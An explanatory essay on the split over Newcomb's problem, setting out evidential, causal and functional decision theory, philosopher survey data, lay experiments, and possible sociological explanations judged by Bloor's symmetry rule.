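# Why decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem: social and philosophical explanations

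## What is the disagreement, and what would a sociological explanation of it look like?

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. Someone must choose between taking one box and taking two, and a predictor with an excellent record has already decided what to put in the boxes by predicting that choice. Decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose, has two standard theories, which normally give opposite answers to the problem. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 book of essays on the subject, quotes Nozick's report of trying it on friends and students. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was, and each half tended to think the other was being silly. Newcomb himself would have taken one box. Wolpert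 and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, recall him asking why anyone would fight a God-like being.

The split now runs partly along group lines. Academic philosophers lean towards two boxes, and survey respondents who list decision theory as an area of specialization lean further that way. The rationalist community, the readers and writers around the website LessWrong (founded in 2009), many of whom work on AI safety, overwhelmingly favors one box. Shulman (2013), in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, compared the two groups. About 61% of the decision theory specialists in a survey of philosophers chose two boxes, while about 61% of respondents to a LessWrong survey chose one and under 7% chose two. Both groups include people who have thought hard about the problem. If only the arguments influenced them, we would expect the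 groups to agree more than they do, unless one group had heard better arguments or was better at judging them.

### The problem and its arithmetic

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give a version with the usual sums in *Functional Decision Theory*. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. She has since left, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes. The agent knows all this and may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

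| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing, so it is better whatever the predictor forecast. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. But the predictor is nearly always right, and when she is right, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxer gets $1,000.

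Both standard theories tell the agent to maximize expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. (Dollars stand in for value here.) They disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome *given that* the agent performs the act. Given that she takes one box, the chance that the opaque box is full is 99%; given that she takes two, it is 1%. So:

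One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT recommends one box by a margin of $979,000, but it would recommend one box even if she were much less accurate. If she predicts both kinds of chooser with accuracy *p*, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *p*. EDT therefore recommends two boxes only when *p* is below 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. At 51% accuracy, one-boxing leads by $510,000 to $491,000.

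The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the guaranteed $1,000. A commenter on Shulman's post asked what people would do if the opaque box could hold only $1,500. By the same algebra, the threshold would then be about 83%. The commenter's predictor is right 999 times in 1,000, so EDT would still recommend taking one box, but someone who took one box mainly because $1,000 is trivial next to a million would no longer have that reason. One reader replied that he would switch to two boxes, then changed his mind.

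Causal decision theory (CDT) sets aside what the act would be evidence for and counts only what it would bring about. The agent cannot now affect the contents of the opaque box, so CDT assigns a single probability, *q*, to its being full, and uses that *q* for both acts:

One box: $1,000,000 × *q*.

Two boxes: $1,001,000 × *q* + $1,000 × (1 − *q*) = $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000.

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of *q*. The predictor's accuracy does not appear in the comparison, so the difference would be the same even if she were infallible.

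An agent who fully expects to take both boxes will think the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty, so *q* is 0.01. CDT and EDT then both value two-boxing at $11,000. They differ only on one-boxing, the act she does not expect to perform. EDT values it at $990,000, because one-boxing would be strong evidence that the million is there. CDT values it at $10,000, because the million is probably not there and taking one box would not put it there.

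### Three theories

EDT is the view that you should choose the act that, taken as evidence, would lead you to expect the best outcome. Richard Jeffrey developed its classic form in the 1960s. The value of an act *a* is the sum, over possible outcomes *o*, of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the act and U(*o*) is how good the outcome is. You can think of this as ranking acts by how much you would welcome the news that you had performed them. Jeffrey saw no difference between preferring an act as news and preferring to do it, because the agent "makes the news", in a phrase quoted in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*. The theory needs no account of causation, which Jeffrey considered an advantage. It does require the agent to be uncertain what she will do, because a probability conditional on something that has no chance of happening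 is undefined.

CDT is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and causation with a coin of unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next one will too, but doesn't cause it to. In one standard formulation, CDT replaces the probability of a state given the act with the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do *a*, then *s* would obtain". In Newcomb's problem, the prediction has already been made, so "if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one box" is exactly as probable as "if I were to take two boxes, the prediction would have been one box". A causal theorist can admit that learning she had taken one box would be good news. James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, calls an act's value as news its "auspiciousness"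 and its value as a means its "efficacy", and holds that we should choose acts only for their efficacy.

Soares and Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, proposed functional decision theory (FDT), the view that you should choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who supposes that one of them correctly shows a different sum must suppose the same of the other. A good predictor has, in effect, run the agent's reasoning in advance. So when an FDT agent considers taking two boxes, she supposes that her procedure outputs "two boxes" both in her own head and in the predictor's model of her, which makes the opaque box 99% likely to be empty. Her expected payoffs are the same as EDT's,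 $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two, so she takes one.

FDT and EDT give different recommendations when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone's reasoning. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, EDT recommends not smoking, since smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. On FDT, as on CDT, one may as well smoke, because the lesion does not model anyone's decision. But FDT's approach has an unsolved technical problem. A fixed procedure has only one possible output on a given input, so applying FDT requires working out what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory general method for doing this, and they call it the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

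### Holding a theory and choosing a box

Two-boxers usually accept causal decision theory (CDT) and one-boxers usually accept evidential decision theory, but there are several exceptions. Spohn is the clearest. He had worked out his own version of CDT by 1976 and was, in his words, "an ardent two-boxer" for decades, but *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) argues that causal theorists should one-box. Two-boxers who hear that one-boxers end up richer commonly answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, an answer Spohn came to find self-pitying.

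Spohn's new argument stays within CDT. He separates the act of taking a box from the decision to take it, which he treats as the whole state of mind that produces the act. If a person is committed to one-boxing before the prediction, that commitment can cause both the prediction and the later act through ordinary forward causation. On this account, she should commit to one-boxing because of the effects of that commitment, and she carries it out when she reaches the boxes. The argument requires people to have been committed all along to an answer they may never have thought about. Spohn grants that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

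Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that EDT recommends taking two boxes. On his account, a rational agent's choice comes from her beliefs and desires, and the predictor presumably based her forecast on these. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires therefore gets no further evidence about the forecast from her choice. The opaque box is as likely to be full whichever choice she makes, so she should take both boxes for the extra $1,000. CDT can also be used to argue for one box. Spencer describes an argument by Huw Price and Yang Liu that, if causation depends partly on the agent's own perspective, an agent in Newcomb's problem may count as causing the million to be there. Others recommend one box on grounds that are neither evidential nor functional, for instance because they think rationality applies to dispositions before it applies to single acts.

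Surveys usually ask people which choice they would make, rather than which theory they accept. Even among specialists, the number of two-boxers is an imperfect measure of the number of causal decision theorists, and two-boxers who have never studied the subject may not hold any decision theory. People's choices and their theories therefore need separate explanations, and a cause may affect one without affecting the other. For example, a student could take two boxes by instinct and later learn CDT as the theory that justifies the instinct.

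### What might explain who takes which box

A sociological explanation says that people hold a view because of their group, their teachers, their incentives or their route into a field. Here we need to explain a difference between groups. Shulman asked LessWrong roughly this question when he asked how much various factors had each contributed to the divergence, and several of the candidate explanations below appear in his post or the replies.

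Shulman observed that philosophy undergraduates divided about evenly while the faculty favoured two boxes. This may be a training effect, in which studying decision theory changes people's minds. A selection effect would fit the observation equally well. Nobody might change their mind, but students who already find two-boxing natural might be more likely to take up the subject, or to stay in it long enough to be hired. Both effects can operate together, and researchers cannot distinguish them with a survey taken at one moment.

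People also take views from one another. Someone unsure of the answer may defer to those who seem to know, or go along with the majority because dissent is uncomfortable. Shulman raised the possibility that social pressure, together with posts that almost all argued for or assumed one-boxing, had enlarged the one-boxing majority on LessWrong. In academic philosophy, students can take views from their teachers, so a few influential supervisors could pass a theory down through several generations of doctoral students.

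A community's aims may matter too. A philosopher who wants to know which act is rational once the boxes are filled is asking a different question from a programmer who wants to know which decision procedure to build into a machine that others can inspect. Shulman suggested that thinking about what to program could shift intuitions towards one-boxing. Individual temperament may also play a part. One reply to his post proposed that two-boxing appeals to people who pride themselves on being rational, and that one-boxing feels like magical thinking to them. Another reader resented being the predictor's plaything.

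The two camps may also be answering different questions. Wolpert and Benford argue that one-boxers and two-boxers tacitly interpret the story as two different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor's accuracy is fixed and the player sets how likely she is to take each option. In the two-boxer's game, the player's choice is independent of the prediction by stipulation. Each answer is correct for its own game, and no one can play both at once. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* suggests that some people misread the problem in a simpler way, taking one box because they suspect the choice affects the prediction backward in time, which the problem is meant to rule out.

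Finally, people may hold their views because the arguments for them are good. Most decision theorists would explain their own view this way, and the explanation should be tested alongside the others. But it can account for a difference between groups only if the groups have met different arguments or differ in how well they weigh them. Everyday experience is unlikely to provide a neutral check on those arguments. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the issue between the causal and the evidential theory. In most ordinary choices, an act is evidence for good results only because it tends to produce them, so the two theories recommend the same act.

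### The rule of symmetry

Explanations of this sort are easy to misuse, because people can assume an answer to Newcomb's problem and then give reasons for the view they share and social causes for the one they reject. A convinced two-boxer will be inclined to say that specialists take two boxes because they have understood the dominance argument, and that LessWrong readers take one because Yudkowsky told them to. A convinced one-boxer can reply that LessWrong readers noticed who gets the million, whereas philosophers absorbed two-boxing from their supervisors.

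Sociologists of knowledge have a rule against explaining true and false beliefs by different types of cause. David Bloor, a member of the Science Studies Unit at the University of Edinburgh, proposed it in 1976 as one of four requirements of what he called the Strong Programme, which are reproduced in *SOCI 325*, a set of course materials on the sociology of science. The sociology of knowledge should look for the causes of belief. It should be impartial, explaining true and false beliefs, and rational and irrational ones. It should be symmetrical: "The same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs." And it should be reflexive, applying to sociology itself. According to *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, impartiality and symmetry are widely accepted among sociologists of scientific knowledge.

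In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte 2007), Bloor says that symmetry requires equal curiosity about true and false beliefs. Critics have often taken the rule to imply that all beliefs are equally valid, or that evidence has no influence on what scientists think. Bloor replies that the rule could not even be stated unless beliefs divided into true and false. He calls the idea that scientists respond to society and never to evidence a "completely indefensible" reading of his programme, and he states in his first requirement that causes other than social ones help to produce belief.

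For Newcomb's problem, the rule requires looking for the same kinds of cause on both sides. Anyone who examines Yudkowsky's influence on LessWrong should look as hard at the influence of prominent causal theorists on their students. Anyone who credits specialists with having followed an argument should ask whether the rationalists followed one too. The search may still find that conformity explains much of one group's view and little of the other's. Because the rule allows for this, it is weaker than Bloor's wording, which could suggest that the explanations must come out alike. Even with the weaker rule, the inquiry can begin before anyone has settled which answer is right.

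It also applies to the person asking, as Shulman's post illustrates. He takes one box himself, and he began from the fact that most philosophers with an opinion disagree with him. A majority of the LessWrong readers he polled put their confidence in one-boxing at 99% or higher. He treated that confidence as something that also needed explaining, and suggested that opinion on the site might move towards two-boxing if academic decision theorists came and argued for it there.

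## How do professional philosophers divide?

The main evidence on professional opinion comes from two online surveys that the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020. Two-boxing had a modest lead in both, and many respondents chose neither answer.

### The two surveys

For the first survey, reported in *What do philosophers believe?* (2014), Bourget and Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments, 62 of them in the United States and 18 in the United Kingdom. Of these departments, 89 qualified by their rating in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of graduate programmes. Bourget and Chalmers added the other ten for their strength in analytic philosophy, the tradition of explicit, often formal argument that dominates English-speaking departments. They received 931 completed surveys, a response rate of 47.2%. They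 acknowledge that their choice of departments makes the results a much better guide to analytic philosophers than to other philosophers.

Respondents saw only the words "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" They had to remember the details, including how reliable the predictor is, so they may not all have had the same problem in mind. They could accept either answer, lean toward one, skip the question, or choose from a list of other replies, such as "agnostic/undecided", "the question is too unclear to answer", "there is no fact of the matter" and "insufficiently familiar with the issue". The headline figures for each answer count those who accept it and those who only lean toward it equally.

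In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed a wider group. They invited the regular faculty of nearly all philosophy departments with four or more members in six English-speaking countries, along with philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of the 7,685 people invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. The table below gives the main results of both surveys, with a third column showing some of the 2020 answers counted by the 2009 rules.

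| | 2009, 99 departments | 2020, all departments | 2020, comparable departments, 2009 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents counted | 931 | 1,071 | 648 |
| Two boxes | 31.4% | 39.0% | 31.2% |
| One box | 21.3% | 31.2% | 20.1% |
| Other | 47.4% | 30.8% | 48.7% |
| Two-boxers among those who chose a side | 59.6% | 55.6% | 60.8% |

The first column comes from PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*, which list 292 two-boxers, 198 one-boxers and 441 others. The second comes from PhilPeople's *Survey Results* and totals slightly more than 100% because a few people endorsed both answers.

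The rise of eight to ten points in both answers between the first two columns comes mostly from a change in counting. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers counted people who skipped the question, or who did not know the problem well enough, as "other". The headline figures for 2020 leave out the 714 people in this group. When they are included, two-boxing drops from 39.0% to 23.4% and one-boxing from 31.2% to 18.7%, and both answers seem to have lost support since 2009. The 2020 survey also covered a much broader population, and its form made it easier to endorse more than one answer.

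The third column removes these differences as far as possible. It covers 100 departments that Bourget and Chalmers selected by nearly the same criteria as in 2009. It counts respondents as "other" if they skipped the question, said they were unfamiliar with it, or endorsed both answers. On this basis the results hardly changed. Two-boxing fell by 0.2 percentage points and one-boxing by 1.2.

The small remaining difference between the surveys is within the margin of error. For a proportion *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In 2009, 59.6% of the 490 people who chose a side took two boxes, with a margin of 4.3 points. In 2020, 60.8% of the about 332 people at the comparable departments who chose a side took two boxes, with a margin of 5.3 points. The difference is therefore 1.2 points, give or take 6.8. Opinion may have moved a few points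 in either direction, but there is no sign of a large shift.

These margins account only for random sampling error, and the respondents were volunteers. Bourget and Chalmers, in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, mention that respondents in 2009 may have been unusually young, analytic or sympathetic to the organisers' own views. The response rate at comparable departments then fell from 47% to 27%, which made larger biases possible. When the organisers reweighted the 2020 answers to match the whole population by gender and field, the two-boxers' share of those choosing a side fell only slightly, from 55.6% to 55.0%. They could not correct for traits they had no data on among non-respondents, such as a liking for puzzles.

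### Philosophers who do not know the problem

The 2020 headline figures leave out 714 people, 40% of everyone who completed the survey. More respondents skipped this question or said they were unfamiliar with it than did so for any of the other 39 main questions, such as those on free will, God and the nature of time. Newcomb's problem is famous within decision theory, but a large minority of professional philosophers do not know it well enough to have a view, or choose not to give one.

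This affects what we can infer from the percentages about social causes. The philosophers who answered had learned of the problem from a source, perhaps a teacher, a textbook or a colleague, and many will have met the arguments for one side or the other at the same time, so their answers are not first reactions. In a field where few people know the problem, the answers of those who do may depend on how they learned of it.

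Bourget and Chalmers also asked philosophers to guess the results of the 2009 survey, and 216 members of the target faculty did so. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that the received wisdom of a community depends less on what most members believe than on what most members *believe* most members believe. Philosophers misjudged their colleagues badly on many questions, but on Newcomb's problem their average guess was that 60.0% of those who chose a side would take two boxes, and the true figure was 59.6%. Individual guesses were much less accurate, missing by 15.7 points on average. Still, the profession as a whole did not think that nearly everyone two-boxes, and if philosophers were following the majority of their colleagues, that majority was slim. A student of decision theory might pay more attention to the specialists, but nobody was asked to guess the specialists' views.

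### The specialists

In 2009, 19 of the 31 respondents who listed decision theory as a specialization took two boxes, which is the 61% that Shulman quoted. Rob Bensinger, a contributor to LessWrong, collected the later figures in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Of the 48 specialists who answered in 2020, 73% took two boxes and 21% took one. Only 22 specialists were at departments comparable with those of 2009, and of these, 73% took two boxes and 23% took one.

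"Specialist" is a loose label here because respondents chose their own areas from a list. In 2009 they could name up to six, so some specialists may work mainly on something else. The surveys also covered only philosophy departments, so they mostly leave out economists, statisticians and computer scientists who work on decision theory.

Bensinger, who thinks that specialists are "astonishingly wrong" about the problem, looked at the figures for comparable departments and judged that academic decision theory seemed to have got worse since 2009, though he noted how small the numbers were. They are too small to support that judgement:

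| Specialists | Two-boxers | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 19 of 31 | 61% | 44% to 78% |
| 2020, comparable departments | 16 of 22 | 73% | 54% to 91% |
| 2020, all departments | 35 of 48 | 73% | 60% to 85% |

Among specialists at comparable departments, the share of two-boxers rose by 11 points, with a margin of error of 25 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 37. If two or three of the 22 specialists had answered differently, there would have been no rise. Using all 48 specialists narrows the margin only to 21 points and compares two different populations. The earlier total of 31 specialists also includes any who skipped the question, whereas the later totals do not.

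The evidence for a gap between specialists and other philosophers is much stronger. Among respondents in 2020 who chose a side, 77% of specialists took two boxes, compared with 54% of everyone else, a difference of 23 points with a margin of error of about 13. Few of the survey's other questions divided specialists from non-specialists so sharply. One of the widest gaps was in belief in God, at 78% among philosophers of religion and 17% among other philosophers. So there is a real difference to explain, whether by a training or a selection effect.

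### Other fields

Bensinger also tabulated the answers for every other field with enough respondents. The table below shows a selection of these results, limited to comparable departments and excluding people who skipped the question or did not know the problem. Respondents could list several areas, so one person may appear in more than one row.

| Field | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
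| Decision theory | 22 | 23% | 73% |
| Gender, race and sexuality | 13 | 23% | 54% |
| 20th-century philosophy | 23 | 13% | 43% |
| Social and political philosophy | 62 | 19% | 48% |
| Philosophy of language | 100 | 25% | 47% |
| Philosophy of mind | 96 | 25% | 45% |
| Epistemology | 129 | 32% | 47% |
| Metaphysics | 123 | 32% | 44% |
| Normative ethics | 102 | 32% | 42% |
| Philosophy of mathematics | 19 | 32% | 37% |
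| Applied ethics | 50 | 34% | 38% |
| Philosophy of cognitive science | 50 | 32% | 36% |
| Aesthetics | 14 | 29% | 21% |
| Greek and Roman philosophy | 17 | 41% | 29% |

Only two fields in Bensinger's full list lean towards one box, and both groups are small. Specialists in Greek and Roman philosophy favoured one box by seven to five, and aestheticians by four to three. Suppose that in every field, 60% of the philosophers who choose a side would take two boxes. Chance would then produce at least seven one-boxers in a group of twelve about 16% of the time, and at least four in a group of seven about 29% of the time. In a list of more than two dozen fields, we should expect a couple of results like these even if field made no difference.

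The larger fields are more informative, but they do not differ much. Among those who chose a side, about 65% of philosophers of language and about 57% of normative ethicists took two boxes. The margin of error on that 8-point gap is roughly 16 points. Decision theory differs from the rest of philosophy, but the order of the other fields may be mostly noise.

### Is it distance from analytic philosophy?

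Bensinger offered an explanation of the order, which he called a low-confidence guess made after seeing the data. He thinks that the general public takes one box more often than two and that analytic philosophers do the reverse. He suggested that aestheticians, historians of philosophy, philosophers of religion and applied ethicists fall in between because they have had less exposure to analytic culture. This would be a social explanation, in which philosophers pick up two-boxing along with the rest of the analytic tradition.

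Comparing departments gives it some support. The comparable departments have a larger share of analytic philosophers than the profession as a whole, and they lean further towards two boxes, by 43% to 28% against 39% to 31% in the full survey. The contrast is sharper if we subtract these leading departments from the full survey (assuming that it includes everyone at them), which leaves about 216 two-boxers and 202 one-boxers. Among philosophers who chose a side, two-boxers are then about 60% at the leading departments and 52% elsewhere, which is close to an even split. The difference is 9 points, with a margin of error of 7.

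Several fields do not fit this explanation, however. Bensinger expected philosophers of gender, race and sexuality to lean towards one box if distance from analytic philosophy were the main cause, but they favour two boxes by 31 points. With only 13 respondents, this could easily be an accident. Bensinger imagined that a single email thread among colleagues could win over most of the few people in the field who had heard of the problem. But the 62 social and political philosophers also fit poorly, favouring two boxes by 29 points, while metaphysicians, who work at the centre of the analytic tradition, favour them by only 12.

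Metaphysics, the philosophy of mathematics and the philosophy of cognitive science are exceptions of the opposite kind, because they are thoroughly analytic but two-boxing has only a small lead in them. Bensinger offered a second explanation for these fields, that their members are clear-headed enough to see through bad arguments for two-boxing. Together, the two explanations can accommodate almost any result, because a field's lean towards one-boxing can be attributed either to knowing little analytic philosophy or to being good at it. The second explanation also breaks the rule of symmetry by assuming that one-boxing is correct. A two-boxer could equally say that social and political philosophers reasoned clearly while the metaphysicians were misled. Bensinger grants that he would need further tests and comparisons to be confident of any of this.

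A more direct test is to ask philosophers which tradition they belong to, as Bourget and Chalmers did in 2009. They list the 16 answers most strongly correlated with identifying as analytic, including realism about the external world and switching the trolley in the trolley problem. No answer to Newcomb's problem is on the list, although the weakest correlation there is only about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The test is not decisive, because most respondents at these departments were analytic philosophers, which left little variation, and because the calculation treated people unfamiliar with the problem as neutral, which would dilute any correlation. But if absorbing the analytic tradition were a powerful cause of two-boxing, we would expect a stronger correlation.

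### Age, gender and country

Other background traits are no better at predicting answers to Newcomb's problem. For the 2009 data, Bourget and Chalmers list the answers most closely correlated with gender, year of birth and region of employment, and none of them concerns Newcomb's problem. The weakest correlations on those lists are between about 0.08 and 0.10, so any correlation with answers to Newcomb's problem was probably smaller. The corresponding lists for 2020 also cover nationality, the region where respondents took their doctorates and their areas of specialization. Newcomb's problem appears on them once: specialists in decision theory were less likely to take one box, with a correlation of −0.13.

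## How do people with no training in decision theory answer?

To find out whether studying decision theory turns people into two-boxers, we need to know how people answer before they study it. In polls and experiments since 1973, the share of untrained people who take one box has ranged from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Most of the older results favour one box, while the newer ones depend heavily on how the researchers presented the problem.

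### Early evidence

The oldest large body of answers comes from readers of *Scientific American*. Martin Gardner described the problem in his mathematics column in July 1973, with an argument for each side, and many readers wrote in. Gardner printed Nozick's report on their letters the following March, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The other 22 did not pick a side: 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some way of cheating, and four argued that the predictor could not exist. One-boxers made up 71% of those who picked a side. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* gives a larger count, 483 of 652, or 74%. Nozick reports no such total and says only that he read more than 650 pages of letters, but the two shares are so close that it matters little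 which count is right.

The letters also gave reasons. Many one-boxers calculated expected value as EDT does and saw no further difficulty. Others treated the choice as if it came before the prediction. Robert Heppe of Virginia wrote that the situation was equivalent to one in which the human "moves first and openly". Some readers would take one box if the predictor made its forecast after they had begun thinking about the problem, and both if it did so before. Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer, would take both as a gesture in favour of free will, though he expected the second box to be empty. So people could give the same answer without reasoning alike or picturing the same situation. The letter writers were also not typical of the public, since they had read both arguments and cared enough to write in.

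In the first controlled study, in 1979, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found that 17 of 19 participants would take one box. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for the share of one-boxers is about 67% to 99%. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* questions whether the participants understood that their choice could not affect the prediction.

### Quasi-magical thinking

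In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to rule out backward causation by giving the predictor an ordinary method. Their 40 participants had already answered dozens of questions about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Neal (2026) quotes the last question in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Participants read that a program developed at MIT had analysed their earlier answers and predicted this one. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. They also read that, so far, 92% of the people who chose only Box B had found the 250 points there, compared with 17% of those who chose both.

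On those figures, one-boxing has an expected value of 230 points under EDT, and two-boxing has 62.5. Twenty-six participants (65%) took one box and 14 took two. The margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a one-boxing rate anywhere from 50% to 80%.

*Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky's article on the experiment, interprets one-boxing as "nonconsequential" reasoning, in which people fail to think through what their choice would achieve in each possible case. Some of the participants had shown this pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting when they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperating when they did not know it. Similarly, a one-boxer might take both boxes if she knew that Box B was full, or if she knew that it was empty, but take only Box B when she does not know. Shafir and Tversky attributed this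 to *quasi-magical thinking*, in which people act as though they could influence something already settled, without believing that they can.

But a person can show the same pattern without any magical thinking. An EDT agent takes one box when she doesn't know what is in the box, because her choice is evidence about it, and takes both once she knows, because her choice gives her no further evidence. Shafir and Tversky could infer quasi-magical thinking from one-boxing only because they held that there are no grounds for one-boxing without backward causation, a claim decision theorists disagree about. They also looked for mistakes only among the one-boxers, though some of the 14 two-boxers may have made one too, for instance by ignoring the program's record.

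Neal, who thinks two-boxing is correct in any version of the problem that could be staged today, doubts that the experiment tested the problem properly. The MIT program did not exist, though participants seem to have believed in it. The stakes were about a dollar and the session took about 40 minutes, so participants had little reason or time to deliberate. Shafir and Tversky did find afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers, which makes the story more realistic. But they chose the rule to fit these same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on others.

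### Two large polls

The largest polls have come from the media. *The obvious problem that no one can agree on*, a video by Yost and Mebius for the science channel Veritasium, reports that the *Guardian* polled more than 31,000 people in 2016 and found 53.5% for one box and 46.5% for two. Veritasium's own poll of its audience drew more than 24,000 responses, two-thirds of them for one box.

For samples of this size, the margin of error from chance is about 0.6 percentage points, but the two polls differ by 13 points. Something other than chance must explain the difference, such as the wording or the kind of person who follows each outlet and votes. Either could also have shifted both polls away from what the general public would say, and more votes would not correct for that.

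### Two experiments with opposite results

The clearest evidence that presentation matters comes from two experiments that the philosopher Preston Greene and colleagues report in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*. They replaced the boxes with a game show. The host offers you $1,000, which you may take or refuse. Before the show, a machine predicted which you would do. If it predicted that you would refuse, the show has already transferred $1,000,000 to your bank account. Otherwise, the show transferred nothing. The machine has made two million predictions without an error. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing, and taking it to two-boxing.

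In the first experiment, 84 of the 99 people whose answers counted (84.8%) refused the money, which made them one-boxers. In the second, 31 of 92 (33.7%) refused it, and the other 61 were two-boxers. One-boxing was therefore 51 percentage points lower in the second experiment, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

Greene and colleagues had changed three things:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
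|---|---|---|
| How the machine predicts | Not explained | It uses information collected before the show |
| Questions about the payoffs, asked before the choice | Two, about outcomes in which the machine is right | Four, including outcomes in which it is wrong |
| Website used to recruit US residents | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Prolific |

The added sentence about the machine should make people less inclined to assume backward causation. Greene and colleagues doubt that it was the main reason for their result, because Shafir and Tversky had included a similar explanation and still found a majority for one box. They think the questions mattered more. On their account, people tacitly assume that two things which almost always go together are causally connected. People can keep that assumption while they think only about cases in which the machine is right, but when they have to say what they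 would receive if it were wrong, they notice that the money is either in their account or not, whatever they do next.

This is plausible, but the experiments cannot confirm it. All three changes came at once, and nobody assigned participants at random to one version or the other. The users of the two websites may also differ in ways that affect their answers. The explanation depends on whether participants thought their choice could affect the prediction, but the comprehension questions covered only the payoffs. As printed in the paper, the last two of the four questions are identical, and none covers the case where you take the $1,000 after the machine predicted that you would. This is probably a misprint. If participants did see that version, they had to consider the $1,001,000 payoff twice but were not asked about the $1,000 that a two-boxer can expect.

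Even if the questions caused the reversal, we would still have to decide which experiment better captured what people think without training. Greene and colleagues consider the second better controlled because it did more to remove a causal misunderstanding, but they acknowledge that the first may have primed people to one-box by mentioning only the outcomes in which the machine is right. A one-boxer could object that the second primed people to two-box. It asked participants about the machine being wrong as much as about it being right, although the machine had made no mistakes in two million attempts, and it led them through most of the dominance argument just before they chose.

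The number of exclusions adds to the uncertainty. Greene and colleagues recruited 343 people for the first experiment and excluded 244, then recruited 320 for the second and excluded 228, or 71% each time. They excluded anyone who failed the instruction or attention checks or answered any payoff question wrongly. They also excluded people who made a mistake about a separate story about a pill, included to study attitudes to past and future events, so someone who understood Newcomb's problem could still be excluded.

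There is good reason to exclude people who misunderstood the case, since they were answering a different problem. But the results then describe an unusually careful minority, not the public. If we count everyone recruited and make no assumption about how the excluded people would have chosen, the share of one-boxers could be anywhere from 24% to 96% in the first experiment and from 10% to 81% in the second. These are extreme limits, but they overlap so much that the two full groups might not have differed at all. The second experiment also set a harder test on the Newcomb story, so it may have kept more people who like to work through every case. Careful reading does not by itself produce two-boxers, however, since the people who passed the first experiment's checks were overwhelmingly one-boxers.

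### What two-boxers would like to learn

Both experiments also tested whether lay two-boxers think like causal decision theorists. After choosing, participants imagined waking up the next morning with no memory of their choice, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. Joyce distinguishes an act's value as news from its value as a means, and on that distinction a causal theorist who takes the $1,000 should still hope to learn that she refused it.

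Most lay two-boxers did not draw the distinction:

| | Preferred to learn they had taken the $1,000 | Preferred to learn they had refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxers, first experiment | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Two-boxers, second experiment | 56 of 61 | 5 of 61 |
| One-boxers, first experiment | 8 of 84 | 76 of 84 |
| One-boxers, second experiment | 1 of 31 | 30 of 31 |

Greene and colleagues conclude that something other than this distinction leads non-philosophers to take two boxes. If so, philosophers who explain two-boxing by appealing to causal efficacy are not just putting what ordinary two-boxers think into technical language.

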